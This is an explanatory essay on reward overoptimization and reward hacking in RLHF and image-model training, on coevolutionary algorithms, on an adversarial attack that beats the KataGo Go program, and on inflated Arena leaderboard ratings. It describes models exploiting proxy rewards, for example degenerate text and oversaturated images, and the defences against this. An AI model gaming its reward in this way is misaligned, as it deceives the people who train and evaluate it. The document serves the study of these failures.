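Learned reward models go wrong even when their errors seem to have light tails. The standard experiment dates from 2022. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI's researchers let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences and then optimized language models against the proxies' scores. Because the gold model could score the results too, the researchers could watch the proxy and the objective separately. The gold score rose at first and then fell, following a simple formula:

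gold score = d × (α − β × ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence reaches 20. It falls to 1.1 by a KL divergence of 80, while the proxy's score may still be rising.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem. At a given distance from the starting model, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score.

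Kwa and colleagues think the gold score fell because the proxy's errors were related to quality. Suppose a reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but very noisy for middling ones. Hard enough selection will then produce middling answers with lucky errors, because a very high score more often comes from luck than from quality. Win rates based on the same scores wouldn't help, since these answers would also win their comparisons.

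OpenAI's proxies learned from comparisons, but the language models trained on the proxies' scores, so the experiment couldn't show whether the scores caused the overoptimization. Direct alignment algorithms don't use a separate reward model. They train the language model directly on people's comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimize too. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with human answers from the dataset, and OpenAI's formula fitted the resulting win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

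The researchers also added a length correction to the training objective, in case the models were just learning to write longer answers. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but overoptimization continued and may have become worse.

Training on comparisons can also bring back an unbounded quantity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that always wins has an infinite lead in score. If annotators compare each pair only once, the preferred answer has won every time, so training can keep widening its lead. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Azar and colleagues proposed instead maximizing the chance of winning, which can't exceed 1.

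More recent work has asked how far training can usefully go with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the improvement in true quality:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

If all answers are relevant to a given prompt, 1,000 comparisons can support an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations in true quality. A million comparisons raise this limit to only 5.4 standard deviations. Developers who allow more KL divergence than the data can support gain nothing and risk overoptimization.

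The limit grows so slowly because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The model assumes that answers are independent, so the comparisons give no information about the rest, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve rises very slowly with M. This part of the proof would also hold if annotators gave each of those answers its exact score, because scoring the best answer doesn't improve it. Exact scores could still bring the result closer to the limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that comparing every pair in a smaller pool, then choosing by win rate, gets within a factor of about 1.4 of that limit when there is plenty of data.

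The formula was tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. On this account, the number of answers that annotators judge matters more than whether they score or compare them.

### Replacing scores with win rates in an image model

A more direct test keeps the training method the same and changes only the reward. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. The model generates eight images for each prompt, and the training method, GRPO, reinforces each image according to how its reward compares with the others'. In the usual version, a reward model scores each image. In Pref-GRPO, a judge compares all 28 pairs of images, and each image's reward is its win rate against the other seven.

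Training on scores damaged the images in ways that depended on the reward model. With HPSv2, colours became oversaturated, and image quality collapsed after about 160 training steps while the scores kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. Adding HPSv2's scores to those of a third model reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Wang, Li and colleagues saw neither problem with Pref-GRPO.

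Pref-GRPO used a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, so the improvement could have come from the judge rather than the win rates. The researchers therefore ran another version that kept UnifiedReward and turned its scores into win rates. For example, an image that scored higher than five of the other seven got a reward of 5/7.

They tested the results on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets up to five requirements. They also used GenEval, an existing test of whether images match their prompts, and an automatic rating of how attractive the images are.

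| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Turning the scores into win rates raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points, and changing the judge as well raised it by another 5.14. On GenEval, the two steps added 0.85 and 2.40 points. Most of Pref-GRPO's advantage on these tests therefore came with the new judge, which may be better at judging images. The experiment can't separate that possibility from the benefit of seeing two images together. The paper gives no margins of error for these results, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

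Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the win rates themselves are the main reason for the stability. Their best evidence is a set of images that became much less dark after the conversion to win rates. Looking at the images matters because the automatic ratings could miss the damage. The model trained on HPSv2 scores got a higher aesthetic rating than the original model, even though its images tended to be oversaturated.

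Pref-GRPO also worked almost as well when the researchers reversed a random 10% of the judge's verdicts, with its UniGenBench score falling from 69.46 to 67.92. But random reversals don't consistently favor one kind of image, so this doesn't show how training would respond to a judge that always prefers dark images.

### What ranking does to small gaps and outliers

Wang, Li and colleagues blame the damage on what they call an illusory advantage. Reward models often give similar images almost the same score, so the standard deviation within a group is tiny. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which turns negligible gaps into large advantages. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is larger, which the researchers argue prevents the amplification.

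However, Pref-GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation too, which cancels the extra spread. For example, suppose four images have scores that differ by only 0.01 at each step:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Advantage from scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Win rate | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Advantage from win rates | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

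The advantages are identical, so converting the scores to win rates has no effect on training for this group. If the fourth image scores 3.50 instead, the advantages from scores become −0.64, −0.58, −0.52 and 1.73, while those from win rates stay the same. The first and third images are still only 0.02 points apart, but ranking amplifies that gap much more, since their advantages differ by 1.79 with win rates and by about 0.12 with scores.

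The explanation in *Pref-GRPO* therefore can't be right as it stands, but ranking does limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, one image with an extreme score can get an advantage of up to 2.65, while the top image in a ranking without ties gets 1.53. If unusually dark images also got unusually high scores, this limit could explain why the conversion reduced the darkening. The published results don't show whether they did.

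GRPO already limits the effect of outliers to some extent. Suppose model B writes ten answers, one containing the exploit and the other nine equally good. The exploit answer gets an advantage of 3 whether it scores 30 or 3,000. It also gets an advantage of 3 if GRPO uses win rates within the group, because it beats the other nine answers and they all tie with each other. So neither version of GRPO would stop the exploit from becoming more common. B's win rate in the opening example was low only because its ordinary answers lost to A's.

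Dropping the division by the standard deviation would help with small gaps only if the rewards are scores. The advantages in the table would range from −0.015 to 0.015 with scores, but from −0.5 to 0.5 with win rates, because ranking has already removed the information that the images are almost equally good.

One solution is to count only clear wins. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did this when training a model that generates videos of unusual driving situations, such as a car spinning on the spot. The model generates 16 videos for each situation, and a preference model compares pictures of the same car from each pair of videos. A win counts only if the preference model is more than 85% confident. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this requires a lead of more than 1.73 points, so a trick worth 0.1 points would not count as a win, but neither would a real improvement of 1 point.

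Zhang and colleagues compared this method with training on scores from a separate model built on the same image model. The preference model picked the better picture in 95% of test pairs, and the scoring model in 91%. Training on win rates made the cars look more realistic, while training on scores helped less and sometimes produced artefacts. The researchers support this comparison only with example pictures.

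The comparison probably favored win rates for reasons unrelated to ranking. The confidence threshold applied only to win rates. The scoring model also limited every score to between 0 and 1, and its confidence that one picture was better was the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Even a score of 1 against a 0 gave only 73% confidence. Training may therefore have pushed scores towards 0 and 1, leaving little difference between pictures of similar quality.

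Win rates within a group can't show improvement over time, so Zhang and colleagues compared new videos with ones the model made before this training. The preference model increasingly favored the new videos, but it also supplied the reward, so this result doesn't rule out reward gaming.

### Rewarding the chance of beating a fixed answer

A fixed reference can also be part of the reward itself. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, do this with a method called Preference As Reward, or PAR. The starting model writes a reference answer to each prompt, and a reward model scores both that answer and the new one. The reward is then

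reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

This is the Bradley-Terry model's formula for the chance that the new answer beats the reference. It rises quickly when the two answers are close and then levels off:

| Lead over the reference | Reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

A small increase in the score adds about a fourteenth as much reward at a lead of 4 points as at a lead of 0.

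In the opening example, with A's answers as the references, A would get an average reward of 0.50 and B would get 0.34. C would get 0.525, compared with 0.73 for a model whose answers were really worth 7. Like a win rate, this reward limits the effect of rare, large errors, but it doesn't count a tiny lead as a full win. It still ranks C above A, and an exploit that worked every time would get almost the full reward of 1.

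Fu and colleagues tested PAR on a small language model, Gemma2-2B, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts. The table gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, after one pass through the training data and at the point when each model did best on a separate test set.

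| Reward used in training | Win rate at the end | Win rate at the best point |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score kept within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Logarithm of the chance of beating a strong reference score | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Score rescaled to between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

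The model trained on unmodified scores had collapsed by the end of training. Asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote about "celestial gardens" and "cosmic threads". PAR prevented this collapse, so developers no longer had to stop training at exactly the right moment, but the resulting model was no better than those the other methods produced at their best. The PAR model also didn't collapse when Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, though they expect reward hacking eventually if training continues long enough.

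PAR is a bounded absolute score, although it resembles a comparison. For any one prompt, r_ref is a constant, so PAR ranks answers exactly as the reward model does. Using PAR instead of the raw score affects training only because training maximizes an average. Fu and colleagues also found that capping the score reduced reward hacking without using a reference answer.

The limit has to stay fixed, however. The second method in the table also limits the reward, but its limit rises whenever the average score rises. A model can therefore keep increasing its reward by gradually raising its scores, which may be why this method failed.

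When Fu and colleagues applied the sigmoid to the raw score, without first subtracting a reference answer's score, the results were much worse. Because a reward model's zero is arbitrary, ordinary answers to a prompt may score 5, where the sigmoid is almost flat and a better answer earns hardly any extra reward. Subtracting the reference score moves the steepest part of the curve to the scores the model starts with. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

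The training method also matters. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO instead of PPO, even with unmodified scores, and PAR was only slightly better late in training. They think GRPO was more stable because it doesn't need a critic, a second model that PPO trains to predict future rewards. But Wang, Li and colleagues did see reward hacking with GRPO, which means removing the critic isn't enough to prevent it. The two teams used different kinds of models, rewards and tasks, so it's hard to tell why their results differ.

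Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, made the judging stage comparative as well. Their method, Pairwise-RL, uses a reward model that takes the new answer and a fixed reference answer together and estimates the chance that the new one is better. It does this with the answers in both orders and averages the results, so two identical answers always get 0.5.

The ByteDance team tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter model. The model scored 52.3 overall on the company's internal tests when trained with the method, compared with 50.9 when trained with ordinary PPO. The method also did better on six of eight public tests. The largest gain was 4.0 points, on a reasoning test called KOR-Bench, and the largest loss was 1.5 points, on a programming test.

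Many of the public tests have correct answers, so a judge's preference for a certain style is less likely to explain the gains. But Pairwise-RL changed the reward model as well as the reward. On ByteDance's own data, the new reward model agreed with human preferences in 69.5% of cases, compared with 65.8% for the old one, and that could have produced the gains by itself. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the gains to less reward hacking, but test results alone can't confirm that.

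Their experiments also show how much the choice of reference matters. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from the starting model and used the one that an ordinary scoring model scored highest as the reference. They then trained a smaller model with references chosen from different numbers of answers.

| Reference answer | Overall result |
|---|---|
| A single sampled answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
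| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better references gave better results up to 30, after which results declined slightly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the decline came from the scoring model, whose highest scores may have been unreliable. If so, choosing the references was itself a case of Goodhart's law, but the decline is small enough to be noise.

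The worst of five answers made a better reference than a single random one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the worst of five being more consistently weak, which makes the reward more comparable across prompts. A random answer may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so beating it means something different each time.

Once the model leads even a good reference by 4 points, another point raises its reward by only 0.011. This reduces the gain from reward hacking, but it also removes most of the incentive for real improvement.

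## When the opponent improves too

Developers can keep a reference useful by letting it improve along with the model, so that winning stays difficult. Researchers have studied this since about 1990 in evolutionary computing. An evolutionary program keeps a population of candidate solutions and copies the best ones with small random changes, called mutations, over hundreds of generations. In coevolution, the candidates compete against opponents that also evolve.

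Coevolution researchers call the proxy "subjective fitness", which is a candidate's success against its current opponents. They call the goal "objective fitness", which is the candidate's quality by an outside standard. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) describes coevolution as aiming at progress in objective fitness "by proxy of subjective fitness". Cartlidge's *Rules of Engagement* (2004) gives the example of tennis, where it's hard to define what makes a good player but easy to count victories.

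### Hillis's sorting networks

Daniel Hillis had the early success with coevolution in 1990, when he used it to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list of numbers in order. Each comparison takes the numbers at two positions in the list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Five comparisons are enough to sort any four numbers. For 16 numbers, the best known network, found by hand, used 60 comparisons.

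Hillis first evolved sorting networks against randomly generated lists, and the best one needed 64 comparisons. After a few generations most networks could sort most of the lists, so the lists no longer separated good networks from better ones. He then let the lists evolve too, favoring those that the networks failed to sort. This produced a network that needed 61 comparisons.

Evolving opponents may also be harder to game than fixed ones. In Cartlidge's tennis example, a player who always faces the same right-handed opponents can win by learning tricks that work only against right-handers. If the opponents evolve, those who fall for the tricks lose and disappear from the population, so the tricks soon stop working.

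Hillis had two advantages that most users of coevolution lack. He started every network with the first 32 comparisons of the record 60-comparison network, which already sort the vast majority of lists. He could also measure objective fitness exactly, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones can sort any list. Checking a 16-number network therefore takes only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests.

### What the number games showed

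In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001), Watson and Pollack designed three games in which anyone can see the objective fitness but the algorithm can't use it. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, summarise the results.

In Watson and Pollack's simplest game, each individual is a number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Each individual in two populations of 25 plays 15 members of the other population. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) defines subjective fitness in such a game as the average number of sampled opponents with lower objective fitness, which here means a lower number. A 60 therefore gets the highest possible score against opponents in the 50s and zero against opponents in the 70s. Competition between the two populations nevertheless drove both up to the maximum.

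When each individual met only one opponent, the populations periodically disengaged, meaning that one side won every contest. Members of the same population then had identical records, so the algorithm had no basis for selecting one over another.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, made disengagement more likely by giving one side an advantage. Each individual was a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the string with more ones won. Mutations were three times as likely to produce a one as a zero on the side they called the parasites, and equally likely to produce either on the other side, the hosts. In a typical run, the two sides disengaged for about 25 generations, re-engaged by chance, and then disengaged for another 250.

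Both sides got worse during these periods, while the parasites' win rate stayed at 100%. A host with 90 ones has many more ones than zeros, so mutation alone reduces its number of ones by about 1.2 per generation. Without selection to correct this, the hosts drifted down towards 50 ones and the parasites towards 75.

Watson and Pollack's second game gives each individual ten numbers, and the objective is to be high on all of them. Two individuals are compared only on the number where they differ most, and the one with the higher value wins. Suppose one has a 6 in every position, totalling 60, and the other has a single 10 and nine 4s, totalling 46. The largest difference is between the 10 and a 6, so the second individual wins despite being worse on nine numbers. In their experiment, the populations specialised in a few numbers at a time, and no true generalists evolved. This failure, called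 overspecialization, happens because an individual gains more from one decisive strength than from all-round quality.

In the third game, the number on which two individuals are closest decides the contest. This makes the comparisons intransitive, as an example with two numbers each shows:

| Champion | Total | Challenger that beats it | Deciding number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | 9 | (1, 6) | Second: 6 against 5 |
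| (1, 6) | 7 | (2, 4) | First: 2 against 1 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | (4, 5) | Second: 5 against 4 |

A population that always replaces its champion with a challenger that beats it will repeat this cycle forever, even though two of every three replacements lower the total. The result was worse in Watson and Pollack's populations, where, according to Noble, selection sometimes lowered objective fitness. He distinguishes this from the random drift that follows disengagement.

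A decline of this kind isn't inevitable in an intransitive game. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed the third game with two numbers and no upper limit. Their single candidate takes small random steps and keeps each step that beats its previous position. Half of the winning steps raise both numbers, and the other half raise one but lower the other by more. The average winning step still raises the total, by about a quarter of the longest step allowed, and they proved that the candidate improves at a steady rate. With an upper limit, the candidate approaches the best possible position but never settles there.

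In other games, the average winning step points in the wrong direction. Each candidate still beats the one before it, but later candidates almost always lose to much earlier ones. If the winning steps balance exactly, the candidate wanders at random, though Funes and Pujals point out that such a balance is extremely unlikely.

Cycles can also occur without intransitivity, because candidates only have to beat their current opponents. A tennis player who never meets a good server gains nothing from a good return, so a population of such players may lose that skill and have to evolve it again later.

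Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, found that overspecialization in transitive games can cause more trouble than intransitivity. They also proved that a large class of coevolution problems closely resembles the number games. A judge whose preferences never run in a circle could therefore lead candidates to specialize too narrowly.

### When both sides settle for a draw

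Coevolution can also stop at a mediocre stable state, in which neither side would gain by changing although both could be much better. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess programs that take turns to play white. If every program deliberately loses whenever it plays black, they all win half their games, as they would if they all played as well as possible. Two workers who agree not to work hard create the same problem, but evolution can produce it without an agreement.

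A population can get stuck in this way even when its members are trying to win. Suppose some programs have to predict coin tosses. If half of them always guess heads and the other half always guess tails, on average they are right half the time, just like programs that guess at random. But an opponent that always tosses heads would defeat every program that always guesses tails.

Fitness sharing, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew developed for coevolution in the 1990s, keeps a population varied. Each opponent is worth one point, split among the candidates that beat it. If ten candidates beat opponent X, each gets 0.1 points, while the only candidate to beat opponent Y gets a whole point. This makes the population less likely to converge on the same few skills.

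Cartlidge and Bullock tested fitness sharing in a matching game. Every host and parasite is a string of 100 heads and tails. Each match uses a coin biased towards whichever the parasite has more of. If the parasite has 57 heads, for example, the coin lands heads 88% of the time. To win, the host must match at least 30 of the parasite's heads if the coin lands heads, or at least 30 of the parasite's tails if it lands tails.

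Without sharing, the hosts kept switching between mostly heads and mostly tails as the parasites adapted to them. Sharing stopped the cycling, but the hosts split into two stable groups, one good at matching heads and the other at matching tails. A host from either group couldn't win when the coin landed the other way, and the population won only about half of its contests.

### Opponents that don't try to win every time

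Cartlidge and Bullock's own solution, reduced virulence, takes its name from biology. A parasite that kills all its hosts soon has nowhere to live, and many natural parasites are fairly mild. In an ordinary coevolutionary algorithm, the parasites that win most often have the most offspring. Reduced virulence changes this with the formula

fitness = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where x is the parasite's number of wins as a share of the most successful parasite's. Fitness is highest when x equals λ. If λ is 1, a parasite should win as often as possible. If λ is 0.75, it does best by winning three-quarters as often as the most successful parasite, and one that wins every time has a fitness of 0.89 instead of 1. If λ is 0.5, winning every time gives a fitness of zero.

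The parasites that now have the most offspring are those that some hosts can beat and others can't, so contests with them show which hosts are better. In the game with ones and zeros, a λ of 0.75 kept the two sides engaged throughout a typical run. In the matching game, a λ of 0.5 produced hosts that could match both heads and tails. When the researchers combined it with fitness sharing, the hosts first split into two groups and then became generalists.

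Weaker opponents also put less pressure on the hosts to improve. Cartlidge measured this cost by having a single population compete against itself, which made disengagement impossible. The table gives the average share of ones after 600 generations, over 30 runs:

| λ | Win rate with the highest fitness | Share of ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | As high as possible | 99.1% |
| 0.75 | Three-quarters of the best | 94.8% |
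| 0.5 | Half of the best | 75.1% |

Maximizing the win rate is therefore best as long as the comparisons remain informative. When they stop being informative, even random opponents produce better hosts. Hosts that faced new random opponents every generation reached about 60 ones, because a few happened to be at the right level, while disengaged hosts fell to 50. Reducing virulence after the two sides had disengaged made no difference, because there were no partial successes left to favor.

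Cartlidge then returned to sorting networks, this time for 13 numbers. He measured the share of all possible lists that the best network could sort, but did not let the algorithm use this figure. Both levels of reduced virulence did significantly better than ordinary coevolution, especially in small populations. With opponents drawn from the whole population, ordinary coevolution did no better than random lists until each side had at least 100 members. Hillis had used populations of around a million, which may be one reason he didn't have this problem.

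Neither fitness sharing nor reduced virulence restores an anchor, since both only change how candidates earn fitness from their current opponents.

### Keeping old opponents

Rosin and Belew's hall of fame partly restores a fixed standard of comparison. It keeps the best individual from every generation, and new candidates must compete against a sample of these old champions as well as current opponents. If a population loses its counter to an old strategy, the champions that used that strategy will start to beat it. Cartlidge reports that the method has improved results in several domains.

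The hall of fame also gradually removes the advantage of having opponents that improve. If candidates meet old champions at random, the latest champion is one of ten possible opponents after ten generations but one of 1,000 after 1,000. Cartlidge argues that the contests then become almost the same as a fixed test, and that candidates can again get stuck at solutions that no small change would improve. Other researchers have kept only the champions of the last ten generations, which takes less computation and gives recent opponents more weight, but then the reference opponents also change over time.

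Testing against old opponents doesn't always give a candidate a direction either. Funes and Pujals also studied a method in which each new candidate has to beat several of its predecessors. For a class of symmetric games, they showed that this keeps the candidate moving in the most common winning direction, if there is one. In a perfectly balanced game, the candidate still wanders at random, no matter how many predecessors it has to beat.

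Researchers can also use old opponents only to monitor progress, without changing the training. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack call the lack of an outside measure a loss of accountability. Earlier methods compared the champions of different generations, which shows little about the rest of the population. Bader-Natal and Pollack instead keep entire generations and compare the newest with the oldest in the archive by testing both against all the stored opponents. In the number games and rock-paper-scissors, this let them distinguish real progress from disengagement and cycling.

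With 500 generations and 25 individuals on each side, the full comparison takes 500² × 25 × 25, or about 156 million contests. Keeping only every tenth generation reduces this to about 1.6 million.

Cartlidge recommended a similar check for England's exams, where syllabuses and exam papers adapt to each other. In 2004 he suggested that a small group of pupils could take a fixed, secret exam every year. The National Reference Test, which began in 2017, works similarly.

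However, an archive contains only opponents that the process has already produced. If none of them exploited a particular weakness, beating them all doesn't show that the weakness is absent.

### How amateurs' tricks beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play is coevolution with a single population. A program trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve exactly as fast as it does. TD-Gammon, an early success, became one of the best backgammon players in the world. Cartlidge notes that backgammon may suit self-play unusually well, partly because the dice add variety to the games.

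KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained another program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games, even though amateurs could beat it. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then capture the ring.

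Amateurs therefore beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, a cycle like the one in the third number game. People could also learn the trick, and in 2023 a strong amateur used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's training games hadn't exposed the weakness, because neither copy of the program played this way. KataGo had become much stronger against ordinary opponents, so its high rating wasn't simply inflated. But results against those opponents couldn't show how it would do against a very different one.

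Attempts to fix the problem have had limited success. KataGo's developers added positions from such attacks to its training. Other researchers tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack. But in work published in 2024, researchers trained new attackers against each defence, and the attackers still won most of their games, usually with variations on the original attack.

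### Language models that compete

Recent methods for training language models through competition differ in whether the opponents change. In Elo-Evolve, a method from 2026, a model competes against several other language models, and a judge decides which answer is better. The opponents stay fixed, but how often the model faces each one changes, because the method uses Elo ratings to choose opponents near the model's current level. This keeps the comparisons informative without losing the fixed references.

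The trained model also improved on two outside tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, where it outperformed models trained on scores or with a fixed choice of opponent. However, both tests use a language model as the judge, so they may share some biases with the judge used in training.

SPIRAL, a method from 2025, trains a model by having it play simple games, such as tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker, against its current self, so the opponent keeps changing. The model's overall win rate stays at 50% however good it becomes, which means progress has to be measured another way. SPIRAL's developers used maths and reasoning tests that were not part of the training, and the models improved on them. The rules of each game decided who won, so there was no judge whose taste the model could exploit.

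R-Zero, also from 2025, trains two copies of a model together, one to write maths problems and the other to solve them. The problem-writer's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts at a problem agree on an answer, a rule that resembles reduced virulence. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. Over three rounds, results on outside maths tests rose, but the share of most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% as the problems got harder. The solver's reward couldn't reflect this decline, because it measured only agreement with the most common answer.

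## Leaderboards built from votes between pairs

Arena is a public website that ranks language models. Its models face rivals that keep improving, as competitors in coevolution do, but people decide which model wins. The site opened as Chatbot Arena in April 2023 and later became LMArena, and Arena announced its present name in January 2026. Customers and investors treat its rankings as a sign of quality, so AI companies have good reason to seek a high rank.

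### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad, and sees the models' names only after voting. One practical reason for using comparisons is that it would be hard to get so many voters to score answers by the same standard, according to the founders' account of the site, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

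Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to produce ratings, which it publishes. As in chess, a lead of 100 points means a win rate of about 64%. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model had a win rate of only 58% against the model in 20th place. That is a lead of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place, so small chance differences in the votes can move a model several places. Arena therefore also shows a rank spread, the best and worst places a model could have given the margins of error.

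The founders preferred votes because most tests of language models use a fixed set of questions with known answers. These can end up in the training data of a model, which may then repeat answers it has already seen. Fixed tests also stop separating the best models once they all get nearly everything right, and they can't easily cover requests without a correct answer, such as a wedding speech. Arena's visitors bring new prompts every day, and there is no answer key to leak. The ratings also have no maximum, so a better model can always overtake the current leader if voters notice the improvement. If two answers both look excellent to voters, the votes will split evenly even if one answer is much better.

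### Voters who became harder to please

Voters who click "both are bad" on Arena are making an absolute judgment that neither answer is good enough. Arena's data therefore show how absolute and relative judgments from the same voters change over time.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It uses only pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that the developer never updates. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But the ranking held steady, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend.

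New voters can't explain all of this, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address. Chen and colleagues think people got used to better models and raised their standards, though voters may also have become better at spotting flaws. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, difficulty and topic, but they didn't have the text of the prompts, so they could have missed some changes in what people asked.

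Arena's absolute verdicts hid much of the models' progress because the voters' standard rose as the models improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. In England's exams, by contrast, it was relative grades that hid changes in performance.

Comparisons could show the progress because some models stayed unchanged and kept receiving votes. Chess has no players whose skill stays fixed, which is one reason its ratings can drift.

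### Why the best of many variants looks too good

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many variants and published a rating only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

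Publishing only the best result inflates a rating even if all the variants are identical, because the highest rating usually belongs to a variant that was lucky in its votes (the optimizer's curse). A student who took 27 versions of an exam and reported only the best mark would have the same advantage. Comparing answers doesn't cancel this luck, because each variant gets its own set of votes.

A rough formula gives the size of the effect. Against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, and ignoring ties, the standard error of a rating is about

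(400 / ln 10) × 2 / √(number of votes)

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a variant's rating is 6.3 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve averages about 2 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring of 27 identical variants would be rated about 13 points too high.

| Votes for each variant | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +17 | +22 | +25 |
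| 3,000 | +10 | +13 | +14 |
| 10,000 | +5 | +7 | +8 |

At 3 points per place, 13 points could move a model up four places. This is consistent with the rule that a closed pool can't inflate, because the average rating of all 27 variants would still be right. But the public would see only the highest rating.

Singh and colleagues give larger figures, based on simulations in which the variants also differ in quality. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage, but about 100 points for ten variants in their summary. These figures imply very different spreads in the variants' ratings, with standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points respectively.

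In its reply, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. It added that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. For example, adding 3,000 new votes to the original 3,000 reduces a 13-point error to about 6.

Arena's estimate accounts for luck, but variants often differ in quality too. When they do, the winner will usually be better at attracting votes, and new votes will confirm its rating. Arena considers this good, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. But testing several variants gives a company an advantage over one that tests only one, and the chosen model will be the one Arena's voters like best. If their taste differs from what other users need, more votes won't correct the choice.

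Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the site itself. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the ratings gave no evidence of a real difference, because their margins of error overlapped. But a company that could publish only the 1069 would still gain places. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

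Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if its votes came from anonymous testing, until the model has enough votes from after its release. This guards against scores that were high by luck, but some companies can still test more variants than others. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many a company could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants and withdraw an unreleased one before its test is complete, but once Arena begins testing a public model, the company can't stop the test.

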